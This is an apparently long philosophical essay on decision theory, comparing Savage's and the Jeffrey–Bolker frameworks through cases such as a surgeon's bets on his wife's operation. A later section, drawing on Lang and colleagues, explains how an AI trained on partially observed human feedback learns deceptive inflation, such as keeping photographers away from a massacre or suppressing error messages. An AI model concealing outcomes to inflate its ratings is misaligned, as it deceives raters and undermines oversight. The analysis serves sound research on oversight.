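In *Frameworks for preference*, Jeffrey (1974) set out his disagreement with Savage by asking what p and q are when someone prefers p to q. Savage took them to be functions from states to consequences, while Jeffrey and Bolker took them to be propositions, or roughly sets of possible states of nature. In their framework, the agent is part of nature and his acts are part of those states. The economists Michael Balch and Peter Fishburn had proposed a compromise in which the agent ranks pairs of acts and events. Jeffrey welcomed their decision to drop Savage's separate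 set of consequences but objected that they still kept the agent apart from nature. He defended a "fully holistic or naturalistic position", in which an agent ranks propositions, some of which are acts.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, turn this position into two requirements. Richness says that a model of an agent should contain every proposition she can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself. If she can think "I will place an advertisement", she should be able to have a credence in it. Austerity says that the model should contain only what she thinks possible, so that she never has to rank something she is certain can't happen. Both requirements concern the world as the agent sees it, so a model of an agent who believes in angels may contain propositions about angels.

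They argue that Savage's framework fails both tests. It gives the agent credences in sets of states but none in her own acts. It also makes her rank every function from states to consequences, including ones she thinks impossible. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework places her acts in the same algebra as everything else and requires only that the algebra be closed under "and", "or" and "not".

Jeffrey had a further reason for wanting austerity, which Herrmann quotes. Suppose someone is asked to rank a gamble that brings nuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. To take the gamble seriously, he would have to adopt bizarre beliefs about the person offering it and about what causes wars and weather, so his credences would no longer be the ones the gamble was supposed to measure. The same objection applies to a coin that decides what became of the missing friend.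 But the person can consider whether the friend is "happy or dead" without changing any of his beliefs.

One reader replied to Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein that Savage's framework can be rich if we stretch his terms, since a state is whatever determines the consequence once we add an act. States could then include facts about the agent's own mind. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, shows why states still can't represent the acts she is choosing between. If any state is compatible both with her placing the advertisement and with her not placing it, no set of states amounts to "I place the advertisement". If every state settled whether she places it, there would be no state in which to compare the consequences of the two acts, which is the purpose of Savage's table. The same problem affects anything that depends on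 what she does, such as whether she will eat dinner tomorrow.

Neither framework by itself determines what an agent should do. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein distinguish a framework, which represents beliefs, desires and preferences, from a decision rule, which selects an act. Within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, evidential decision theory selects the act with the highest desirability, and causal decision theory selects the act with the best expected effects. But a framework can limit which rules are available. An act is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as its alternatives on the assumption that the agent will choose it. Skyrms (1990) notes that ratifiability can't be defined in Savage's framework, because that framework has no probabilities of states conditional on acts.

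Broome argues that objections to the evidential rule don't affect the theory if we use it only to say how good things would be. The man's hope is a clear case for this use, because he has no decision to make about the friend's happiness but can still judge how good it would be.

### Credences about one's own acts

Many decision theorists think placing acts in the algebra is a mistake. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, holds that no adequate model of a decision may contain the agent's probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. She picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so these probabilities do not affect her choice, and nobody could infer them from her choices.

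Suppose the man is deciding whether to advertise for information about his friend. Spohn's second argument is that bets can't measure his credence that he will. Advertising has desirability 1.1 and not advertising has desirability 2.1, since he would have to pay for the advertisement and it would probably achieve nothing. If money and desirability are on the same scale, he would pay 98 for a bet that returns 100 if he advertises, because he would then advertise and end up with 1.1 + 2 = 3.1, which is better than 2.1. For an ordinary event, paying this price would imply a credence of at least 0.98. But he would refuse to pay 0.1 for a bet that returns 0.6 if he advertises, since advertising would then get him only 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. For an ordinary event, this refusal would imply a credence of at most 1/6. Only the size of the gain matters to him, whatever the odds.

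We do often seem to give probabilities to our acts. Spohn's example is someone who says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes him to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as one where someone offers him 1,000 marks to do it. The remark is no longer appropriate once he has to decide whether to put them on.

If Spohn is right, an agent must lack many other credences too. Suppose the man's credence that a stranger will phone with information is 0.05 if he advertises and 0.01 if he doesn't. If his overall credence that someone will phone were 0.03, his credence that he will advertise would have to be 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03. Spohn accepts that an agent cannot have an unconditional credence in anything that depends on her current choice. He also accepts that some combinations of acts, such as "I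 advertise or I don't", would have no desirability. The man can get the desirability of that combination by averaging, as 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.6, but only if he has a credence that he will advertise. Without that credence, he can't say how good the world is as it stands, even though he can say how good each act would be.

The philosopher Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion from an argument about bets, which Herrmann explains using a reconstruction by James Joyce. Suppose someone offers the man bets beforehand on what he will do. Because he controls what he does, he can choose his act and his bet together. He will bet everything on the act he prefers and then perform it. If bets reveal credences, he is certain that he will do what he prefers and nothing else. But someone who is certain that he won't advertise has no decision left to make about advertising.

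Joyce replied that this describes the man at the end of his deliberation. Before then, he can be unsure what he will do, and his credence can change as he thinks. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that the bet changes the credence it is supposed to measure. The man may think he is unlikely to advertise until someone offers him enough money to do so. Rabinowicz added that Spohn's argument, if it worked, would also rule out credences about what one will do next year, which most opponents of act credences want to allow. Both replies are convincing against the arguments from bets, because they give a good reason not to identify credences with betting odds in these cases.

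They leave unanswered Spohn's first argument, that credences about our own acts play no role in choosing. Elliott replies that we could have these credences even if we didn't use them to choose. He knows that he usually chooses drinks with caffeine, so he can be confident today that he will choose one tomorrow, and confident afterwards that he did. On Spohn's view, his credence would have to vanish at the moment of choice and then return, which conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising credences, doesn't allow.

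Still, the man's credences about his own acts do little to guide his choice. Changing his credence in advertising from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves its desirability at 1.1, because in the formula V(A) = m(A) / P(A), m(A) changes in proportion to P(A). Herrmann finds this role underwhelming. The credence does matter when the man evaluates "I advertise or I don't", or the chance that someone will phone.

Herrmann thinks the framework still isn't rich enough. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases, but the agent's credences and desirabilities don't identify which propositions these are. Herrmann suggests that an agent sees herself as controlling a set of alternatives if her credences in them follow their desirability as she learns more. If the man learned that advertising was free, it would become more attractive and he would become more confident that he would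 do it. If he learned that the friend, if happy, had also forgiven him for an old quarrel, "the friend lives happily" would become more desirable, but he would have no reason to think it more probable. By this test, he sees himself as controlling whether he advertises but not whether his friend lives happily.

### Objections to the framework

Mongin and Baccelli accept that Savage's definitions of act, state and consequence cause trouble, but they don't think Jeffrey solved the problem by using one kind of object for all three. They think a solution must keep the three concepts separate and define them better. Skyrms's discussion of ratifiable acts gives them some support, since Jeffrey's framework can define these acts only after someone reintroduces the distinction between acts and states. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein's distinction between a framework and a decision rule weakens the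 objection. The man doesn't need to separate acts from states to say what he hopes for, though he may need to when deciding whether to advertise.

Their second complaint concerns the algebra. Savage also needs infinitely many states, but other theorists have since proved similar results for finite sets of states. Bolker's theorem has few finite versions, and those lack a satisfactory uniqueness result. This makes the theory awkward to apply exactly to small examples, including the table about the friend, which lists only three basic possibilities. The averaging formula works there, but the theorem doesn't show that the man's ranking of seven propositions would be enough to produce the numbers.

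Mongin and Baccelli also object to the exclusion of propositions with credence zero. Game theorists need such propositions when they ask what a player would do after a move that everyone was certain she wouldn't make. A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* noted that in infinite cases, credence zero doesn't mean impossible. If the friend's distance from the man can be any real number, each exact distance may have probability zero, even though one must be correct. In the algebra made from parts of a line, exact distances correspond to single points, and the man can't rank them. This seems a small loss, since nobody cares about the distance to infinitely many decimal places.

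Regret is a more serious problem. Suppose the man wishes he had gone with his friend on the day the friend disappeared. He is certain that he stayed at home, so "I went with him" has credence zero and can't appear in his ranking. If he had a tiny credence that his memory is wrong, the proposition could be ranked, but its desirability would be that of having gone and forgotten it, which is not what he wishes for.

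Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein accept that austerity limits this kind of thinking, and they count the limit as an advantage. In their example, someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100. When she says that she should have entered the other room, they think the useful part of her thought is a lesson for the next choice. They allow that this doesn't explain every such thought. The man's regret looks like an exception, because he will never face that day again.

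Elliott, who defends credences about acts, has other doubts about Jeffrey's theory. Many philosophers want to use theorems like Savage's to explain what beliefs and desires are in terms of behaviour. This is promising if preferences are dispositions to choose, but Jeffrey's preferences are mental states. If we say that the man prefers his friend being happy to his friend being dead, we are already attributing a desire to him. Elliott also thinks it is common sense that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, but not that they value every proposition at the average value of the ways it could come true.

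This is a strong objection for someone who wants to reduce the mind to behaviour. One could answer it by ranking only things the man could choose, but the theory would then leave out his hope about his missing friend.

Elliott also doubts that the algebra contains the right propositions. For Jeffrey's theory to describe everything an agent believes, the algebra would have to contain exactly the propositions in which she has credences, and the axioms don't guarantee this. They also don't determine what any of the propositions means. Suppose a social worker in another country finds the man's friend living under a new name, calm and in good health, but with no memory of his earlier life. She has to decide whether "the friend lives happily" is true. She could know all the man's credences and desirabilities, and check that they satisfy Bolker's axioms, and still not know whether this is what he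 hoped for.

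## The operation: when what is valued is itself part of the state

A woman is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband, a surgeon, knows the procedure well, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets. Aumann sketched the case in his letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, and the economist Jacques Drèze published the correspondence in 1987. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli made the husband a surgeon and worked out what his bets would show.

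Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. £x will be worth x to him if she lives, but only x/2 if she dies, because he will then enjoy everything half as much. A bet that pays £100 if she lives is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet that pays £100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. Since he values the bet on her survival twice as much, a decision theorist who follows Savage's method will conclude that he puts her chance of surviving at 2/3.

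This husband satisfies all of Savage's postulates, so nothing in his preferences indicates that the figure is wrong. Baccelli considers three other ways he might react to her death.

| If she died, he would be | £x would then be worth | His credence that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | a credence of 2/3 |
| devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | a credence of 1 |
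| cautious | √x | 1/2 | no consistent credence |
| ascetic | −x | 2/3 | her death is less likely than the impossible |

The devastated husband wouldn't care what he won if his wife died, so he would give nothing for a bet on her death. Savage's method treats this as certainty that she will live, and again his preferences violate no postulate.

The cautious husband violates Savage's fourth postulate. Suppose he must choose between a bet that pays if she dies and a bet that pays only if she lives and a wheel of fortune stops in a certain fifth of its rim. The second bet has a 0.1 chance of paying. If the prize is £100, the bet with the wheel is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is £9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore prefers the bet with the wheel when the prize is £100 and the bet on her death when it is £9, and the fourth postulate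 rules out a preference that switches with the size of the prize. The ascetic husband violates the third postulate, because he prefers more money to less in general but less to more if she dies. He would rather bet on something impossible and win nothing than win money on her death.

We also can't learn from his bets how much he wants her to live. If her survival is worth 10,000 to him and she has an even chance of surviving, this adds 5,000 to the expected utility of every bet, just as the happiness of the stranger in Mumbai added the same amount to both of the tree owner's options.

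### Her survival as a state or as a consequence

The bets are misleading because her survival is part of the state and only the money is part of the consequence. The value of £100 therefore depends on the state, but Savage's method assumes that it doesn't. Including her survival in the consequence, as in "£100 and a living wife", would remove this dependence, but the rectangular field assumption would then require impossible acts, as it did in the inflation example. One such act yields £100 and a living wife in the state where the operation has killed her.

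In his reply to Aumann, which Bradley quotes, Savage made the comparison with construction lines. The husband can say how good it would be to have his wife alive and well without supposing that anyone could arrange it, but the theory requires him to say how good it would be in a state where she is dead. Savage also suggested that a consequence is ultimately an experience. This makes the contradiction less obvious, but the theory then no longer represents a man who wants his wife to live.

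Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, shows how common these acts are. He describes a state by listing what would happen under every available action. His example has two actions, owning a firm or not, and two consequences, $100 or nothing. The operation has the same structure, since the couple can accept or refuse it and the wife can live or die. There are four states: she lives either way, she lives only with the operation, she lives only without it, or she dies either way.

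Savage's theory requires a ranking of all 2⁴ = 16 functions from these states to the two consequences. But a function contradicts the description of a state if it has her live in the state where she dies either way, or die in the state where she lives either way. Only four functions avoid both contradictions, and neither constant act is among them. Aumann's letter, as Schipper quotes it, has a shorter example: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise".

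Schipper considers dropping the incoherent acts. But when every remaining act has the same consequence in some state, no choice can reveal anything about the agent's credence in that state. Once the operation has begun and the husband is in the waiting room, he can still bet money, but no coherent act can affect what he most wants, his wife's survival, in any state.

One could also try doing without constant acts, as in a theory by Peter Fishburn that Joyce (1999) discusses in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. For any two events E and F, the theory requires an act that the agent would prefer given E to the same act given F. So there would have to be something the husband could do that would be better if his wife had died than if she had lived. Joyce thinks, for example, that no act would make up for an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes when the alternative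 is a thousand years of peace.

Suppose the husband can influence the outcome, and would pay up to 1,000 for a better anaesthetist. His wife's life is worth 10,000 to him if he thinks this would raise her chance of survival by 0.1, but 5,000 if he thinks it would raise her chance by 0.2. His choice is good evidence that he wants her to live, but an observer can't tell how strongly without knowing how much he thinks the better anaesthetist would help. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues that giving an agent influence over events does not solve this problem in general.

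### Many credences for the same choices

The omelette showed that one can change a man's credences and compensate by rescaling his utilities. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general formula. Let P be the credences that Savage's method yields, and let Q be any other credences that give every state a probability above zero. (For simplicity, suppose that P does so too and that there are finitely many states.) Then for every act f,

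Σ P(s) u(f(s)) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] u(f(s)).

The Q(s) on the right cancels, so the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is also the expected utility of f for an agent with credences Q whose utility for a consequence x in state s is [P(s)/Q(s)] u(x). If utility can vary with the state, the same preferences therefore fit any such Q. Each row below fits every bet the downhearted husband would make.

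| Credence that she lives | Value of £1 if she lives | Value of £1 if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4/5 | 5/8 | 5/4 |

In each row, the credence that she lives times the value of £1 if she lives is 1/2, and the credence that she dies times the value of £1 if she dies is 1/4. The last row might describe a man who is optimistic about the operation but would have to pay for childcare if she died. Savage's method selects the row where the credence that she lives is 2/3, because money has the same value there in both states. Adding any amount to all the utilities in one state, such as the 10,000 for her survival, also leaves his ranking of the acts unchanged.

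Baccelli points out that the preferences still determine a good deal about desires. Within each state that matters to the agent's choices, every representation gives the prizes the same order and the same relative differences in utility. If she lives, for example, going from £50 to £100 is worth as much to him as going from nothing to £50. But the preferences don't determine how utilities compare between states, so an observer can't learn from them how much he values her survival, which is a comparison between states.

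*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler 1991) gives axioms within Savage's framework for preferences whose utilities depend on events. The resulting credences aren't unique. Baccelli thinks any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. He develops an approach that Karni and Schmeidler proposed, in which the agent also ranks hypothetical prospects.

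For example, we could ask the downhearted husband to compare "she dies and you get £100" with a lottery at stated odds between "she lives and you get nothing" and "she dies and you get nothing". If her survival is worth 10,000 to him and £100 is worth 50 if she dies, he will be indifferent when the lottery gives her a 0.005 chance of living, since 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. With enough of these comparisons, we would know the value of money to him in each state, and could then infer his credence from his ordinary bets. Whether this method yields a unique credence depends on the axioms. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) compares two axiom systems for state-dependent preferences, and only one guarantees uniqueness. The other relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability. And since nobody can run a lottery on the wife's life, we have to rely on what the husband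 says he would prefer.

### The operation in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the husband ranks "she lives" above "she dies". He can also rank "she lives and I win £100" and "she dies and I win £100", and the theory doesn't require the money to be worth the same to him in both cases. His ranking shows that he wants her to live, but it doesn't determine his credence that she will, or how good her survival would be compared with how bad her death would be.

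Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes what is left open. P is credence and m is credence times desirability, so V = m/P. As Broome states the theorem, another pair P′ and m′ represents the same preferences exactly when

m′ = am + bP and P′ = cm + dP

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the order of preference from reversing
- cm(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is always true, which keeps its credence at 1
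- cm(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking, which keeps all the credences positive

Dividing m′ by P′ gives the new desirabilities:

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d).

If c is zero, this only changes the zero and the unit. If c isn't zero, it also changes the credences. The formulas are simpler if we always give T a desirability of 0, since b is then 0 and d is 1:

V′ = aV / (cV + 1) and P′ = P × (cV + 1).

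Suppose the husband gives his wife an even chance of surviving, and assigns desirability 1 to her survival and −1 to her death. Let a = 1 and c = 0.5. The new credence that she lives is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the new desirability of her survival is 1/1.5 = 2/3. The new credence that she dies is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the new desirability of her death is −1/0.5 = −2.

| | Credence that she lives | Desirability if she lives | Desirability if she dies |
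|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds husband | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Optimistic husband | 0.75 | 2/3 | −2 |

Both men's desirabilities average to 0, and the two men rank every proposition in the same order. For example, suppose death before midnight is as likely and as bad as death after it. The even-odds husband then gives "she lives or she dies before midnight" a desirability of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. The optimistic husband gives it (0.5 − 0.25)/0.875 = 2/7, which is also the result of applying the transformation to 1/3. Although their rankings agree, the first man thinks that the operation is a toss-up and that the good news would be as good as the bad news would be bad, while the second thinks that she will probably live but that her death would be three times as bad as her survival would be good.

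The formula for P′ also shows which credences can change. If learning a proposition would be neither good news nor bad news, its desirability is 0 and its credence stays the same. Propositions about the wheel of fortune are examples, as long as nothing depends on the wheel. So the husband's preferences fix his credences about things that make no difference to him, but may not fix his credence in what he most hopes for.

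The wider the range of the even-odds husband's desirabilities, the more narrowly his ranking limits his credence in her survival. The optimistic husband's numbers fit that ranking only if every proposition has a desirability above −2 for the even-odds husband. If the even-odds husband's desirabilities run from −1 to 1, his ranking fits any credence strictly between 0 and 1. If other matters widen the range so that it runs from −4 to 4, the credence must be between 0.375 and 0.625, and if it runs from −100 to 100, the credence must be between 0.495 and 0.505.

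According to Broome, Bolker and Jeffrey explain that their theory determines less than others do because it doesn't require the agent to rank impossible gambles, so it is based on fewer preferences.

### When the credences are unique

Uniqueness returns if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. The number cV + d must be positive for every proposition. If V has no upper limit, c can't be negative, and if V has no lower limit, c can't be positive. So c is 0 and d is 1. The credences are then unique, and the desirabilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as in Savage's theorem.

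It isn't enough for desirability to be unlimited in one direction. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, a desirability of 1,000 becomes about 1.996, and no desirability, however high, reaches 2. The same preferences can therefore have one representation with no upper limit and another with an upper limit of 2.

Savage's theory excludes unbounded utilities, because they would let an agent combine prizes into a gamble of infinite value. In the St Petersburg paradox, prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, nobody can assign chances to prizes at will, so this argument doesn't apply.

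But the husband's preferences may not be unbounded. Broome says that unbounded preferences must have no best and no worst proposition, but that this isn't sufficient, and he finds Jeffrey's exact condition "intuitively opaque". An observer also can't learn the husband's credences just by asking him for more comparisons. Any finite list of comparisons covers finitely many propositions, whose desirabilities lie between a highest and a lowest value, so his answers will always fit more than one set of credences.

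Joyce repairs this by asking about beliefs directly. He adds a second ranking, of which propositions the agent finds more probable, and requires both rankings to be coherent under suppositions, such as that the agent performs a certain act. His theorem then yields unique credences, and desirabilities that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that a ranking by probability is enough because, in an infinite algebra like Bolker's, two probability functions that put all the propositions in the same order must be identical. For example, we could ask each husband whether his wife's survival is more likely than the wheel stopping in an arc that covers three-fifths of its rim. The optimistic husband will say yes, and the one who gives even odds will say no.

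Joyce doesn't regard this addition as a concession, because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. That seems right as philosophy, but it doesn't solve the wife's problem. She hired a decision theorist to infer her husband's beliefs from his preferences, and Joyce's method requires him to say which outcomes he thinks more likely.

In 2007 Bradley instead enlarged the set of prospects to include conditionals, such as "if she lives, I win the prize". A set of these can take the place of one of Savage's acts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bradley's result does not need the rectangular field assumption, so the husband doesn't have to rank "if she dies, she is alive and well".

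The two husbands show why conditionals help. Suppose neither expects to win anything, and a small prize would add 0.2 to the even-odds husband's desirability whether his wife lives or dies. "She lives and I win" is then worth 1.2 to him, and "she dies and I win" is worth −0.8. The transformation turns these into 0.75 and −1.33 for the optimistic husband, so the prize adds only 0.083 for him if she lives but 0.667 if she dies. Now let each man compare winning the prize if she lives with winning it if she dies:

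- even-odds husband: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
- optimistic husband: 0.75 × 0.083 = 0.06 against 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.17

The even-odds husband is indifferent, and the optimistic one prefers to win if she dies. We couldn't infer a husband's credence from his bets on her survival alone or from his ranking of propositions alone, but we can tell the two men apart by using both.

### Learning what the husband values

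Someone can pay out on the bets because the husband will know by the evening whether his wife has survived. If he cared instead about a latent variable, such as the happiness of a vanished friend, nobody could pay out, and both Joyce's repair and Bradley's would depend on his answers to questions. Neither theory determines what those answers are about. For example, a hospital may count an operation as a success if the patient is alive thirty days later, which may not be what the husband means by "she lives".

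The choice between the two representations matters to someone who knows more than the husband does and wants to act on his behalf, even though the even-odds husband and the optimistic husband rank everything in the same order. Suppose a drug could also keep his wife alive but bedridden, and he ranks this level with the prospect of the operation, at 0. Another surgeon has seen the latest scans and knows that the operation has a 60% chance of success. She wants to combine her credence with his values.

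If he is the even-odds husband, the operation is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and she should operate. If he is the optimistic husband, it is worth 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.4, and she should give his wife the drug. She can't tell from his ranking of propositions which man he is, so before she can use her better information, she has to find out what he believed when he ranked them.

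## The hidden massacre: valuing a fact against valuing one's estimate of it

*The Pointers Problem* opens with a case in which an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. One of these worlds has a massacre in a country that gets little press coverage. Unless the AI already knows that this matters to her, it has no reason to point it out, and the pictures may not show it. If they don't, she ranks that world about level with a peaceful one, although she would much prefer the peaceful one. If other pictures do show mass graves and she ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that she minds seeing the graves rather than the killing itself.

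Suppose a massacre is worth −100 to her and its absence is worth 0. Her credence that a given world contains a massacre is 0.1, and she thinks the pictures of a world with a massacre would show it half the time.

| Possibility | Credence | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| no massacre, clean pictures | 0.9 | 0 |
| massacre, clean pictures | 0.05 | −100 |
| massacre, pictures of graves | 0.05 | −100 |

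Clean pictures lower her credence in a massacre from 0.1 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, so she values a world with clean pictures at about −5.3. This is the best estimate she can make from what she has seen. But if the world does contain a massacre, its value to her is −100, and she will never know how wrong her estimate was.

### How a learner comes to favour concealment

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of what a system has done, and the developers train the system to do what these people would rate highly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what happens when the raters see only part of what was done. The standard method assumes that they see everything. In the massacre case, it therefore gives the value −5.3 to every world with clean pictures, whether or not the world contains a massacre.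 A system that learns from enough of these comparisons will maximise how good things look to the rater. (The proof assumes that the state of the world determines the pictures, so here the state must include whether a photographer was there.)

Suppose the AI then runs a foreign-aid budget and has three policies to choose from. It can do nothing. It can send peacekeepers, who would certainly prevent the massacre, at a cost of 6. Or it can keep photographers out, at a cost of 1. The woman sees the cost in her taxes but doesn't know what the money is for.

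| Policy | How good it is | How good it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| send peacekeepers | −6 | −5.3 − 6 = −11.3 |
| do nothing | −10 | −10 |
| keep photographers out | −10 − 1 = −11 | −5.3 − 1 = −6.3 |

The learner's order is the exact reverse of hers. The learner keeps the photographers out even though it had no part in the massacre. In a similar example from Lang and colleagues, the learned policy hides bad luck that it did not cause.

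They also prove that any policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of two faults when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. One is deceptive inflation, which means that the policy looks better and the rater overestimates it more. Keeping photographers out has this fault, since it raises the woman's average overestimate from 0, under the peacekeepers, to 0.1 × 94.7 = 9.5. The other is overjustification, which means giving up too much to correct the rater's underestimates. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

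Lang and colleagues tested the theory in small simulations with an artificial rater. In one, an agent had to install software and could suppress the error messages. It learned to suppress them when the rater's credence that a silent log hid a failure was below the threshold the theory predicts. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real raters are this trusting.

The gap between how things look and how they are would close if the rater knew the AI's policy and reasoned ideally. If the woman knew that the AI kept photographers out, clean pictures would tell her nothing, and she would rate that policy at −11. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A more practical idea is to tell the learner what the rater believes when she sees each picture. But even then, her rankings may not determine her values. Here are three people with the same credences:

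| Person | No massacre | Massacre, clean pictures | Massacre, pictures of graves |
|---|---|---|---|
| the woman | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| someone who minds only the pictures | −5.3 | −5.3 | −100 |
| someone who likes secret massacres | −10 | 80 | −100 |

All three raters value clean pictures at −5.3 and pictures of graves at −100, so they give the same feedback. A learner that knew their credences exactly still couldn't tell them apart. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of four simulations where the standard method chose badly. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck.

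*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this ambiguity. It assumes that a rater thinks in terms of features, each with a fixed value to her, and attributes her feedback to the features she believed were present. In a 2017 experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know that they believed this, we can conclude that they like grasping.

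If "massacre" is a single feature for the woman, with the same value whether or not anyone photographs it, only the first row of the table remains. Raising her credence in a massacre from 0.053 to 1 lowers her expected utility by 94.7, so a massacre must be 94.7/0.947 = 100 worse for her than no massacre. This repair assumes that we know which features she uses, and Lang and Forré admit that nobody has an explicit list. If soldiers starve a village by blockading it, she may count that as a massacre, while a learner that looks for gunshot wounds will not.

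The AI could also ask her to rank its actions without showing her any pictures. If she understood the three policies, she would put the peacekeepers first. But Wentworth points out that she may not be able to work out what the AI's actions would lead to, and that some of them may not fit into her model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's model.

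### The fact and the belief in each framework

Neither Savage's framework nor the Jeffrey–Bolker framework confuses "there is no massacre" with "I believe there is no massacre". In Savage's, one consequence can be "a massacre that she never hears about" and another "a massacre that she sees in the news". In Jeffrey and Bolker's, these are two propositions. The woman is indifferent between them and ranks both below "there is no massacre". Someone who minds only the pictures ranks the unseen massacre level with no massacre, and someone who likes secret massacres ranks it higher. So the three people who gave the same feedback about pictures would give different answers about these prospects. The learner failed because it asked about the wrong prospects, and either framework contains better ones. (In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, her ranking may still leave her exact credences open, as the husband's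 did.)

The frameworks differ when she cannot influence the fact. Suppose the massacre, if there was one, happened ten years ago. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, she only has to say which of two propositions she would rather were true. "There was no massacre" has desirability 0, and "there was a massacre" has desirability −100.

In Savage's framework, she would have to rank acts that yield "no massacre" in states where one has happened, just as the husband had to rank acts that gave him a living wife in states where the operation had killed her. She may be able to make sense of such acts, but ranking them is a roundabout way to say whether she wishes the victims had lived.

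### Values that choices cannot reveal

Her actual choices won't show this preference in either framework, just as the tree owner's choices showed nothing about the stranger in Mumbai. Let w be the amount by which a massacre makes things worse for her, and let r(A) be the value of everything else she expects from an act A. If M is the proposition that there was a massacre, then

V(A) = r(A) − w P(M | A).

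Her credence in M is 0.1 whatever she does, so every act loses the same 0.1w and her choices don't depend on w.

What she would pay to learn the truth, or to avoid learning it, doesn't measure w, which is how much she minds that people died. If she cares only about the fact and can't act on the answer, the information is worth nothing to her because, as with the missing friend, the possible good and bad news average out to the −10 she already expects. Someone who pays to find out must be curious or have a use for the answer, while someone who pays not to find out probably wants to protect her peace of mind.

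### Hiding the evidence from oneself

A desirability is the value of a piece of news, so an agent who maximises desirability might seem likely to arrange good news for herself, as the learner did. Jeffrey thought that preferring an act was the same as preferring the news of it because, as he put it, "you make the news".

Suppose the woman runs the aid budget herself and considers keeping the photographers out of a country where a massacre may already have begun. She knows that if she does this, she will see clean pictures whatever happens there. The pictures will then leave her credence in a massacre at 0.1. The act has desirability −10 − 1 = −11, so it is worse than doing nothing. If she lets the photographers work, there is a 0.95 chance of clean pictures, which would be good news, and a 0.05 chance of graves:

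0.95 × (−5.26) + 0.05 × (−100) = −10.

Keeping them out removes the risk of terrible news but also makes the clean pictures worthless as evidence.

Forgetting what she had done wouldn't help. She would later look at the clean pictures and estimate that things were worth −5.3. But desirability depends on the credences she has when she chooses, and "I keep the photographers out and then forget it" is worth −11 to her now. The learner went wrong because it maximised the estimate of a woman who didn't know its policy, whereas she can't be ignorant of her own policy when she chooses it.

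She might still keep the photographers out if she minded the sight of graves in itself. If seeing them were worse for her by a further 30, excluding the photographers would avoid an expected loss of 1.5 (0.05 × 30), and she would give up 1 to do so. She would then be acting for her own comfort, which the theory can represent as a separate value.

If she can use the evidence, she has a positive reason to let the photographers in. Suppose she can send help that makes things 20 better, but only if she sees the graves and so knows where to send it. Letting the photographers work is then worth 0.95 × (−5.26) + 0.05 × (−80) = −9. This is an instance of Good's Theorem, according to which it is always rational to gather reliable information before a decision if gathering it does not itself make things worse.

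### Good news about what one cannot change

Maximising desirability does lead to trouble when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In a version by Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, a game-show contestant can open one door or two. Behind the second door is $10,000. Behind the first is $1,000,000 if a computer program predicted that she would open only that door, and nothing if it predicted that she would open both. The program is right 51% of the time. If her desirabilities are proportional to money, then:

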